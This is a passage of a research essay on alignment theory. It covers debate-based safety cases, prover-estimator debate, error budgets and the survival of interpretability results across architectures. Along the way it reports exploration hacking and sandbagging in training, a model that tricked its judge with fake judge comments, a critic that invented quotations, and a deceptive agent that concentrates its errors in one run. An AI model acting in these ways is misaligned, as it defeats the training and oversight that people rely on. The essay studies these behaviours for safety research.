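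*Natural Latents* (2025) proves that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that two agents can translate between their concepts. To see the idea behind the proof, suppose that the conditions hold exactly and that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the rolls but think in different terms. The two batches are independent once Alice's concept is known, and Bob can work out his own concept from either batch. Independent batches are certain to give him the same answer only if Alice's concept already determines it, so anyone who knows Alice's concept can work out Bob's. If both concepts satisfy both conditions, translation works in both directions.

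This might help with Dreamland. If the difference between counting sheep and counting goats leaves no trace elsewhere, no natural latent of the wider world separates the two states, and a theorist has some reason to merge them before counting options. The count would then depend less on how someone drew the diagram. But an agent could still care about the difference, since natural latents don't determine what it cares about.

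Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents are arguably the only rigorous starting point for the problem so far. They also list what is missing. The mathematics identifies which information matters at a distance, but gives much less guidance on how a mind should represent it. It may pick out temperature and volume as the right variables for a gas without providing the law that relates them. It also doesn't show how to fill in realistic details from a summary.

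A commenter on their plan doubts that natural latents are much progress. The commenter thinks the theory is meant to explain too much from a few examples and groups together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the general concept of a tree. The commenter also suspects that concepts like love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different design might not find them natural. If so, the theory would work best for temperatures and dice, and worst for the human values that people most want an AI to understand.

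It is also uncertain whether trained models fit the notion of an agent. Thorstad mentions this doubt about the argument for power-seeking but sets it aside. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that one can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of goals by inventing a separate goal for every context. Such a description is therefore informative only if a few goals predict what the model does in situations other than those used to choose the goals. They cite an experimental model from Anthropic that cheats in coding tasks but behaves well in conversation. A theory that gave this model a single goal would mispredict its behaviour in one of those settings.

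Future models may fit the notion of a unified agent better. Varied training should strengthen general motives, because a general motive can guide a model through a new task for which it has no habit. However, developers may use so few kinds of reward that a patchwork of narrow habits is enough. A theory of unified agents would then explain little about the models they release, while the Goodhart model would still apply to any trained on a flawed score with a penalty for straying.

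## Theory that fills gaps in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method in its nuclear industry in 1965. Aircraft and car makers use it too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their policies for powerful models.

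The writer of a safety case starts with the claim that a system won't cause some unacceptable outcome. They break it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with a test result, a proof or an expert's analysis, and they list the facts that would undermine each piece of evidence. This turns "Is it safe?" into questions precise enough for a mathematician to work on, such as whether a training method ever rewards a false answer that nobody can refute. Tests alone can't settle that question, because it covers every strategy a model might adopt, including ones no model has tried.

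### A sketch with four claims

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines such a case for a system that doesn't exist yet. In its hypothetical scenario, a company uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. Staff send a question to the agent in an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, such as faked data in a paper about alignment.

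The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest, which here means that its answers are mostly correct.
3. The system stays that honest while the company uses it.
4. The setting tolerates the errors that remain.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make this case convincingly with current techniques. They left some of the evidence boxes in their diagram blank, and several others required proofs that nobody had yet written.

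### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are debating before a weaker judge. Alice submits a large change to a company's software, and Bob says that one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, relying on the documentation of a software library. Bob replies that the company runs a different version of that library. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge can decide correctly after inspecting very little of a debate.

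Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved that it lets a limited judge decide very hard questions correctly if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, which allows obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can find the flaw even if both know it is there.

For example, Alice might claim that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has to say which of these ten claims is false. If only one is false and he has to guess, he has a 10% chance of choosing it. Alice then divides that range into ten, and so on. After five rounds, Bob's chance of having guessed right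 every time is 1 in 100,000, so he nearly always loses even though he knows the number isn't prime.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with this problem by giving Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
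2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and he loses by the size of the error. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses and he gains.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
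5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90%. If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, then, measured against the truth, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which a somewhat larger Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth on average.

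The protocol also rejects some true arguments. If the number really is prime and Alice argues for it in the same way, Bob can again give each range 90% and conclude that the number isn't prime. His small errors about the ranges combine to make him completely wrong about the number. Alice's honest argument looks just like the dishonest one, so the protocol can't safely reward either.

An honest Alice needs an argument that still holds despite a few mistakes. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if the overall answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose the debaters agree that a statement is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it.

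| Alice's argument | False subclaims needed to overturn it | Chance that checking one of them at random finds a false one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support the statement | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of the 99 papers support the statement | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| None of ten ranges contains a factor | 1 | 10% | 10 |

Stable arguments are common where many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, as in much of empirical science. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical subclaims by computer in Lean and using debate for the rest.

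Roughly, their main theorem is that if Alice can nearly always find a stable argument whose parts she can answer, then at equilibrium her answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε. "Nearly always" is very strict here, since exceptions can make up at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, where d is the number of rounds. For an error rate of one in a thousand, ε is 0.0002. With five rounds and ρ = 4, the theorem then allows only about one exception in 20 million questions, and the size of the Bob in the proof grows with the square of that 20 million. The theorem shows that the incentives can favor correct answers, but it is far from certifying a real system.

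An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three coauthors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. A safety case that relied on the earlier proof would have had a hidden gap.

### A simpler protocol and a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the argument is too sensitive to small errors, Bob objects and she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice falsely claims that 66 of the 99 papers support the statement, at least 17 of those 66 subclaims must be false, so Bob has at least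 a 26% chance of picking a false one.

With five rounds and ρ = 4, Bob catches a false answer at least once in every 1,024 debates on average. About 4,700 debates would give him a 99% chance of catching it. Checking every branch of an argument with 99 subclaims at each step would instead take about 9.5 billion human judgements.

The new guarantee applies to each question separately, so unstable questions no longer weaken the result for stable ones. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's best strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which would probably make his strategy harder to learn.

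Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that the debaters can ask for judgements but can't use any knowledge of how people reach them. This result is useful when time is short because it rules out a line of research. Theorists who want debate to handle less stable arguments have to drop the black-box assumption.

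### Has training made the system good at debate?

The theorems describe an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy. The first claim in the safety case is that training has come close to such an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues divide this claim into three parts: a suitable pair of models exists, training has converged, and it has converged to the equilibrium that the theorems describe.

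Proofs can establish the first part but may not help anyone find the models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct their Bob with a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the correct answers.

Some evidence now supports the second part. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to play both roles in debates about mathematics problems, then had earlier and later versions debate each other. After about 40% of training, neither role was clearly improving, and the two weren't cycling through the same strategies.

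The third part is much harder to support. Theorists know how to find this kind of equilibrium quickly in games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between neural networks is too large for that. The safety case still needs a theorem showing that gradient descent on networks gets close to the right equilibrium in a realistic amount of time.

One way it could fail is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying the behaviour that training would reward, so that training can't strengthen it. Suppose a debater has an excellent counterargument but wants to hide it, and so uses it on average only once in ten million debates. Over one million training debates, there is about a 90% chance that the counterargument never comes up. The debater's score then levels off, just as it would if the debater had run out of ways to improve.

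Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that this is possible in practice. They first trained language models to underperform in particular ways, and the models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks, while still doing well on related tasks. Even without this preparation, current frontier models reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training. That is weaker evidence, since reasoning about a strategy is easier than carrying it out through a long training run.

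Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that a model isn't passing up large rewards, but nobody knows how to get one. They suggest using heuristic arguments to predict whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because the model failed to explore, and using susceptibilities from singular learning theory to look for training data that would raise the reward unusually fast. These are among the most concrete proposed uses of either theory.

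Another suggestion is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, Bob probably had no strong strategy left to find. But if Alice and Bob are the same model, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Bob may hold back for the same reason as Alice.

One advantage of an exploration guarantee over many proposed tests for deceptive alignment is that researchers don't have to define "scheming" or work out a model's goals. They only have to show that no strategy within the model's reach would earn much more reward.

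### Asymptotic guarantees

An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low once training time, data or similar quantities are large enough. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms but, as Resolution points out, not for neural networks or any other learner powerful enough to plausibly reach human-level AI.

This is why Resolution plans to assume part of what training does and prove only the rest. For debate, it would assume much of the first claim and prove as much of the second as possible.

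This is a reasonable division of labour when time is short, since a general theory of how networks learn could take decades. But an asymptotic proof shows only that errors eventually become rare, which may require more training than the developer can carry out.

### Does winning at debate mean being honest?

Debate is meant for questions that people can't answer themselves, so nobody can check the second claim by comparing the system's answers with the right ones. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine a process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each endpoint. For the claim to hold, debate must give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process must nearly always be right.

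The theorems about debate address the first, but only for stable questions, whose answers small errors would not change. Buhl and colleagues provide no evidence on whether the questions a company would actually ask are stable. A theorem that describes which problems have stable arguments would help to provide it. Instability should make debate less useful but not less safe, because the protocols are designed to reject unstable arguments.

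It is less clear that the exhaustive process would be right. Alice might use "reliable" in different senses in two subclaims. A judge who sees the subclaims one at a time would accept both and miss the trick. Some truths may also be hard to argue for step by step. An experienced researcher may know from hundreds of past projects that a plan won't work, without being able to prove it.

Even a good argument helps only if the judge is competent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. By design, about half started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Combining several judges' votes,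 weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. One explanation is that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

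Debate clearly helped the human judges, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Training can average out random mistakes but not consistent ones, and a debater that learns what people consistently get wrong will earn reward by exploiting it.

Kenton and colleagues found both the benefit and this danger. They compared debate with ordinary training in which a weaker AI judge scores the answers. Without debate, the model learned to trick the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look as if they came from the judge. It did this in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers.

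However, the critic didn't become honest. Kenton and colleagues told it to accept correct solutions but rewarded it for making the judge reject them, and it learned to quibble about wording. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

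These results are consistent with the theorems, which assume a judge whose answers define the truth, but they show how much of the second claim depends on that assumption. A proof about debate can't establish that people judge well, so this part of the safety case will probably always need experiments.

### Does the honesty last?

Buhl and colleagues support the third claim by continuing to train the model for as long as it is in use. Debate scores every answer and action, and the company regularly updates the model on the results. This weakens one of the conditions for deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues listed in 2019, which is that the model must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

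Some theory supports this approach. With a perfect training objective, the total harm compared with an aligned system is at most proportional to the product of the worst harm from one decision, the number of decisions between updates, and the square root of the total number of decisions. If the first two stay fixed, a hundred times as many decisions raises the limit only tenfold.

The limit doesn't help if a single decision can cause a catastrophe, because retraining would come too late. For such settings, the safety case would need a theorem that a network's good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training. Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas about how to get such a theorem. Even in safer settings, someone has to check that the updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model.

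### An error budget

The fourth claim rests partly on arithmetic. A system that makes one million decisions with an error rate of one in a thousand makes 1,000 errors. A company can tolerate that only if a small number of errors cannot cause a disaster. If a single error could, the company would need an error rate of about one in 100 million to keep the chance of disaster at 1%.

Suppose the million decisions come from 100 runs of 10,000 decisions each, and that sabotaging a paper takes at least 30 bad decisions in the same run. The average run has 10 errors. If errors are independent, the chance that a run has 30 or more is about 1 in 4 million, and the chance that any of the 100 does is about 1 in 40,000.

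But a deceptively aligned agent has no reason to make errors independently. It could make all 1,000 errors in one run and behave perfectly in the other 99, and its average error rate would still be one in a thousand. Buhl and colleagues guard against this by assuming that every error is as harmful as possible and by requiring the limit to hold within each run. The case therefore needs updates fast enough to stop errors from accumulating during a run, and resets that prevent the agent from continuing a plan in the next run.

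They also plan to debate each finished paper several times and accept it only if it passes every time. A false paper with a 20% chance of passing each debate would pass ten independent debates about once in ten million attempts. But the debates share a judging process, so a paper that exploits a consistent human bias could pass all ten.

The 30 is the weakest number in the budget. Buhl and colleagues would get it from experts who work out how an agent might carry out sabotage, and a clever agent might find a way that takes fewer bad decisions. A theorem that proves a minimum number would be ideal, but it would need a mathematical model of everything that could go wrong with a research paper.

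### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety-critical systems at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They begin by identifying hazards, then try to remove each one, reduce those they can't remove, and record who accepts the remaining risk.

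Most AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because test planes don't crash. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork for approving a decision the company has already made. If AI researchers leave out the methods that made safety cases work elsewhere, they can't cite that success as a reason to use safety cases for AI.

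The criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to cases that depend on testing a finished model, because the sketch is mainly about how to train the system, and the training continues during use. But it starts from a trained language model and doesn't cover whether the company should have chosen different data or a design that is easier to inspect. It also includes little about the company, such as who could stop a release.

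A partial answer is that Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as a tool for finding research problems, and it can do that without being a complete case. The missing hazard analysis also looks fixable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that one argument about scheming didn't start from a list of hazards, although engineers would expect it to. The larger case containing the argument made up for this by listing the ways harm could occur and adding controls for them.

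### Risks the case never names

A theorist who chooses problems from a safety case works on gaps that someone has already noticed. The debate sketch includes the claim that its writers have identified all the relevant failures, with expert analysis as the evidence, but a failure they had missed would not appear in the sketch as a gap.

Work on debate has already revealed a risk of this kind. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, but Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win with accurate arguments chosen to convey something else to the judge as well. For example, an agent could correctly argue that an experiment worked while picking its evidence to make the judge trust a particular supplier. Buhl and colleagues had noticed a related problem with papers that are true but misleading, and suggested that other methods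 might have to address it.

Theorists can reduce this bias by also researching which failures belong on the list. They can look for ways a system could satisfy every claim in the case and still cause harm, as Holland and colleagues did for debate. Each new failure would then enter the case through the hazard log that engineers keep throughout a system's life, and it might give another theorist a problem to solve.

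## Whether theory built for today's models outlasts them

A theorist may spend years filling a gap in a safety case, and by then developers may be building a different kind of system. People call such a change a paradigm shift, but the term covers several changes that would damage different results:

- **Architecture.** Developers could change the arrangement of layers and arithmetic in the network.
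- **Training method.** They could replace gradient descent with something else.
- **Learning after deployment.** A model could keep changing while people use it.
- **Unreadable reasoning.** Current models often reason in written text before they answer. Future models might do this work in internal numbers that people can't read.

Most language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small multilayer perceptron then processes each token separately. Each layer adds its results to the lists, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The main alternative is the recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and compresses everything it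 has read into a fixed-size memory.

### What each result depends on

How well a result survives depends on what it assumes. The table starts with the results that assume most about a particular system.

| The result depends on | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One model's weights | ARC's explanation of a 10-parameter network; the bracket circuit in Pythia-1B | A new model has new weights, so someone has to repeat the work |
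| An architecture | The proof that cumulant propagation beats sampling | It needs wide layers in which each neuron adds up many small contributions |
| Gradient training | The stages in the mouse experiment; the behavioural selection model | They describe what repeated small updates strengthen |
| Any learner | The free energy formula; the debate theorems; the theorem about heavy-tailed errors | They concern an ideal learner, players in a game, and probabilities of answers, whatever machinery is underneath |
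| Any agent | The power-seeking theorems; natural latents; the shutdown problem | They assume goals or predictions but no particular way of acquiring them |

A research programme lasts only as long as the most specialised result it depends on. The debate theorems would hold for recurrent networks or even people, but a safety case based on debate also has to establish that training reached the right equilibrium, which is a claim about gradient descent. Similarly, the presumption of independence that ARC uses applies to any computation, including counting prime factors, but ARC would have to rebuild its algorithms for each new architecture.

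If models' reasoning became unreadable, that would harm evidence more than theorems. ARC works from weights, and a debate judge reads arguments written for the judge, so neither depends on readable reasoning. But Jang and colleagues could tell that frontier models were considering holding back during training only because the models wrote this in their reasoning.

### Methods tried on recurrent networks

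By 2024, new recurrent networks matched transformers of the same size at predicting text. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried several methods designed for transformers on two of these networks, Mamba and RWKV.

In one experiment, researchers trained a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and a transformer of similar size to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes, which are simple formulas that read a model's internal numbers, on easy questions in prompts that mentioned "Alice". They tested whether these probes could pick out the true answers to hard questions in the "Bob" prompts. The best probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector for telling "Bob" prompts from "Alice" prompts by their unusual internal activity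 scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.82) than on the transformer (0.85).

They also tested steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. At this size, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer.

These methods probably transferred because they need little besides a residual stream, which Mamba also has. Paulo and colleagues didn't test tools for tracing circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traced Mamba's circuit for induction, in which a model that has seen "Ada Lovelace" predicts "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". The circuit was similar to a transformer's, except that Mamba stored the information about each token one position later. A tool that looked only where a transformer stores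 this information would miss it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that many techniques still don't apply directly outside transformers.

### The same beliefs in different networks

Belief-state geometry is a stronger test because theorists predicted what they would find inside the network. Suppose a machine has a hidden setting, A or B, and prints 1 with probability 80% under A and 20% under B. An observer who starts out thinking A and B are equally likely should give A a probability of 80% after one 1 and 94% after two. With three possible settings, the observer's beliefs correspond to a point in a triangle.

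Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the output of a machine that moves between three hidden states. An ideal observer's beliefs about the current state can be plotted as points in a triangle, where they form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a single linear map from the trained network's activations to the triangle produces nearly the same fractal.

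In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) repeated the test with transformers and three recurrent designs on three artificial processes. They compared the angles between ideal beliefs with the corresponding angles inside the networks. For transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, the fit (R²) was between 0.99 and 1, where 1 is perfect. Networks with random weights failed the test, so the pattern came from training. One of the processes would need infinitely many ordinary hidden states to generate it, but the mathematics of a single quantum bit describes it compactly. The networks' beliefs matched that description.

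This is good evidence that a prediction about networks can survive a change of architecture. The ideal beliefs follow from the data, and tracking them helps a learner predict the data well, whatever its architecture. But every network in the study learned by gradient descent, and the processes were tiny compared with human language. The evidence therefore supports a claim about gradient training, and extending it to all learners is still an extrapolation.

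More recent work extends the theory to richer worlds, though it still studies transformers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that a network can keep a separate belief about each independent part of the world. With five parts of three states each, this takes 10 dimensions instead of 243. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies the theory to agents that exchange information, where each agent's beliefs form a component of the beliefs of the whole system.

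### Where the similarity ends

According to the universality hypothesis, networks trained on similar data develop similar internal structures. Supporting evidence in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) includes image generators with different architectures that produce identical images from the same random seed. Small networks trained to add numbers on a clock face seemed to be a counterexample because they appeared to learn unrelated methods, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) found that they all use the same class of geometric shapes.

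Other results are less encouraging. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. On a scale where 1 means the same geometry, the average similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. A probe trained to recognise correct answers in one model was right 66% of the time when applied to another, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

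Even the high figure is weak evidence that the models learned the same things, because untrained models scored higher on this measure than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks larger can also raise similarity scores artificially. After they corrected for this, most of the overall similarity disappeared, but models still tended to place the same items close together. For example, two models might both place "violin" next to "cello" but differ in how far they place either word from "tractor".

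Circuits can differ considerably even between transformers. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia models, in which every attention head works independently, with Qwen models, in which groups of heads share some of their calculations. Doing 80% of the possible damage to induction required disabling 22 heads in a Pythia model but only six in a Qwen model of about the same size. For recalling facts, the numbers were 50 and one. The two families also had different training data, so the design of the heads may not be the whole cause. Because Qwen's heads share calculations, disabling one shared part can also affect several heads at once.

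An explanation of one network may not carry over to the next even when the architecture stays the same. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that two training runs learn the same features but represent them in different directions, so a researcher has to rotate one network's internal space to match the other's. It predicts that tools that read a network's activity will transfer better than tools that refer to particular weights. ARC's estimators avoid this problem because they start from each network's own weights.

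So far, theories about what networks learn from their data have transferred to new models better than maps of which components produce their behavior. Developers will probably have to redo those maps for each new generation of models, even without a paradigm shift.

### Christiano's forecast and Byrnes's

In 2016, before the transformer existed, Christiano wrote that developers could plausibly reach human-level AI by combining a large neural network with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, then training it with some form of reinforcement learning. He thinks this describes the systems of 2026 well. He expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years.

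Christiano's forecast held up after transformers arrived because it didn't depend on any particular architecture. In 2016 the leading language networks were recurrent, and a theorem about their internal memory would have lost much of its practical value within a few years. His record is a good reason to expect results about gradient training to last, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of results about transformers.

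Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a much larger change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that a different kind of learning algorithm will. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with one brain design, which has changed little since our ancestors lived on the savannah. Byrnes guesses the new AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, and that developers could train it on something like a single gaming graphics card.

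He also expects very little warning. He guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research may separate a new system that seems irrelevant from superintelligence. If so, theorists would have almost no time to study the new systems before they became dangerous, and would have to rely on results that apply to any learner or agent. His longer timeline also gives foundational work more time to finish, so both parts of his forecast favour agent foundations over most near-term theory.

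The cortex is good evidence that other powerful learning algorithms exist, but it doesn't show that language models will stop short of superintelligence, and Byrnes says he won't defend that claim in the essay. Part of his case also looks weaker now. He expected language models to help find the new paradigm only in the way earlier research tools such as Google have. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that stays unsolved despite large rewards, but about 17 months later, Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude models. Byrnes's own test is a different kind of task, in which an AI founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. But models that can do this much research could plausibly find a new paradigm themselves, so the shift he expects would come sooner.

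Fortune (2026) reported in January that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had also said that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic disagree. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks whatever replaces language models may still be a form of deep learning. In that case, results about transformers would be less applicable, but many results about gradient training would probably still apply.

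### Models that remember

Learning after deployment is the change that has already begun. In April 2025, Seth Herd argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that an agent with lasting memory can change its effective values without changing its stated ones. Suppose developers train an agent to be honest and helpful to people. If it concludes while working that some AI systems count as people, and stores this conclusion, it will apply the same values very differently.

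Herd described three ways to provide memory. An agent can summarise its work so far, store notes and look them up later, or go through further training that changes its weights. He knew of no agent at the time that directed its own long-term learning. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* reported a feature that lets Anthropic's agents review past work, identify recurring mistakes and store useful memories for later tasks. Better models also seem to get more from memory. monkfrom.earth quotes Anthropic as saying that having files to keep notes in improved Claude Fable 5's play in a card game three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

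Writing notes to itself doesn't change an agent's weights, so a theory of the weights still describes the network. But the notes become part of the network's input, which is a problem for ARC's plan to learn about real-world inputs by sampling them. The agent chooses some of its own future inputs, and a deceptively aligned one could choose them to mislead.

The debate safety case relies on resetting the data centre after each job. A company that wants its agents to remember earlier jobs would have to keep some information through the reset, and would then need another argument that errors can't build up across jobs.

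Researchers disagree about how much a language model with fixed weights can learn by taking notes. Byrnes imagines a model whose training data contains no linear algebra, and predicts that it couldn't extend the subject even with textbooks and its own notes in its context window. He argues that the ideas build on one another, and that the model would have to work them out again for every token it writes. Another researcher replied that the model might learn to write explanations suited to itself, so that each step could build on the last, but nobody has run the experiment.

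Further training during deployment would be a bigger change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that it may be closer than people assume and would have serious implications for alignment research that treats the weights as fixed. Such training would also make safety test results go out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that evaluators currently test a fixed model, and that their results apply until the developer next updates it.

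Singular learning theory suggests how a model could change after it has been tested. In the earlier example, an ideal learner switches abruptly from solution A to solution B at about 48,600 data points. If a developer tests and releases the model after 40,000, and it keeps learning from similar data, it will switch after roughly 8,600 more, and customers will be using a solution that nobody tested. A real network might switch at a different time or not at all, but the theory at least gives evaluators a reason to keep measuring after release.

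### The odds that a result arrives in time

Suppose there is a 15% chance each year of a shift that would make a result useless. A result that takes two years to produce has a 72% chance (0.85²) of arriving before such a shift, and one that takes six years has a 38% chance (0.85⁶).

The 15% is invented, but Astral Codex Ten offers a rough way to estimate the real figure. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Under this rule, something *a* years old lasts at least another *t* years with probability *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning, which Astral Codex Ten puts at about 16 years old, should last longer.

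| Assumption about shifts | Chance that a two-year result arrives first | Chance that a six-year result arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 15% chance each year | 72% | 38% |
| Lindy's law, for a shift as big as the transformer | 82% | 60% |
| Lindy's law, for a shift as big as deep learning | 89% | 73% |

Astral Codex Ten expects shifts to come sooner than the rule implies, partly because AI will speed up the research. That would cancel some of the benefit of automating theory. If AI cuts a six-year project to three years but also doubles the rate of shifts, the chance of finishing before the next shift is still 38%.

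These figures cover only the time until the theorist finishes, but a result has to stay relevant for some time after that to be useful. If developers need a two-year result for another four years, it must still be relevant in year six, just like the six-year result.

More general results last longer but are less informative about any one model. The power-seeking theorems would still hold after almost any shift, but a developer can't use them to predict whether next month's model will resist being switched off. The bracket circuit is far more specific, but it describes only Pythia-1B. If the chance of a shift is 15% a year, a result that takes six years and that a shift would ruin has to be about 2.7 times as useful as one that would survive any shift. For a result that takes two years, the figure is only 1.4, so specialised work is much easier to justify when it is quick.

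Theorists can sometimes avoid the choice by pairing a general theorem with a quick test of its main assumption. The theorem about heavy-tailed errors, for example, doesn't depend on the architecture, and developers can quickly test its main assumption on each reward model. After a change of architecture, they would have to repeat the test but could keep the theorem.

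## Which of the original questions near-term theory answers

Near-term theory hasn't fully answered any of the original questions of agent foundations, and even a result that holds through every change of architecture can leave them open. Theorists have replaced some of these questions with narrower ones they can work on now, and have mostly left the others alone.

| Original question | Verdict | What near-term theory offers |
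|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Narrower question | Estimates of a network's average output from its weights |
| Embedded world-models | Left alone | Measurements of what small networks believe about small processes |
| Subsystem alignment | Narrower question | When structure forms in training, and how complex it is |
| Robust delegation | Narrower question | A way to check single answers |
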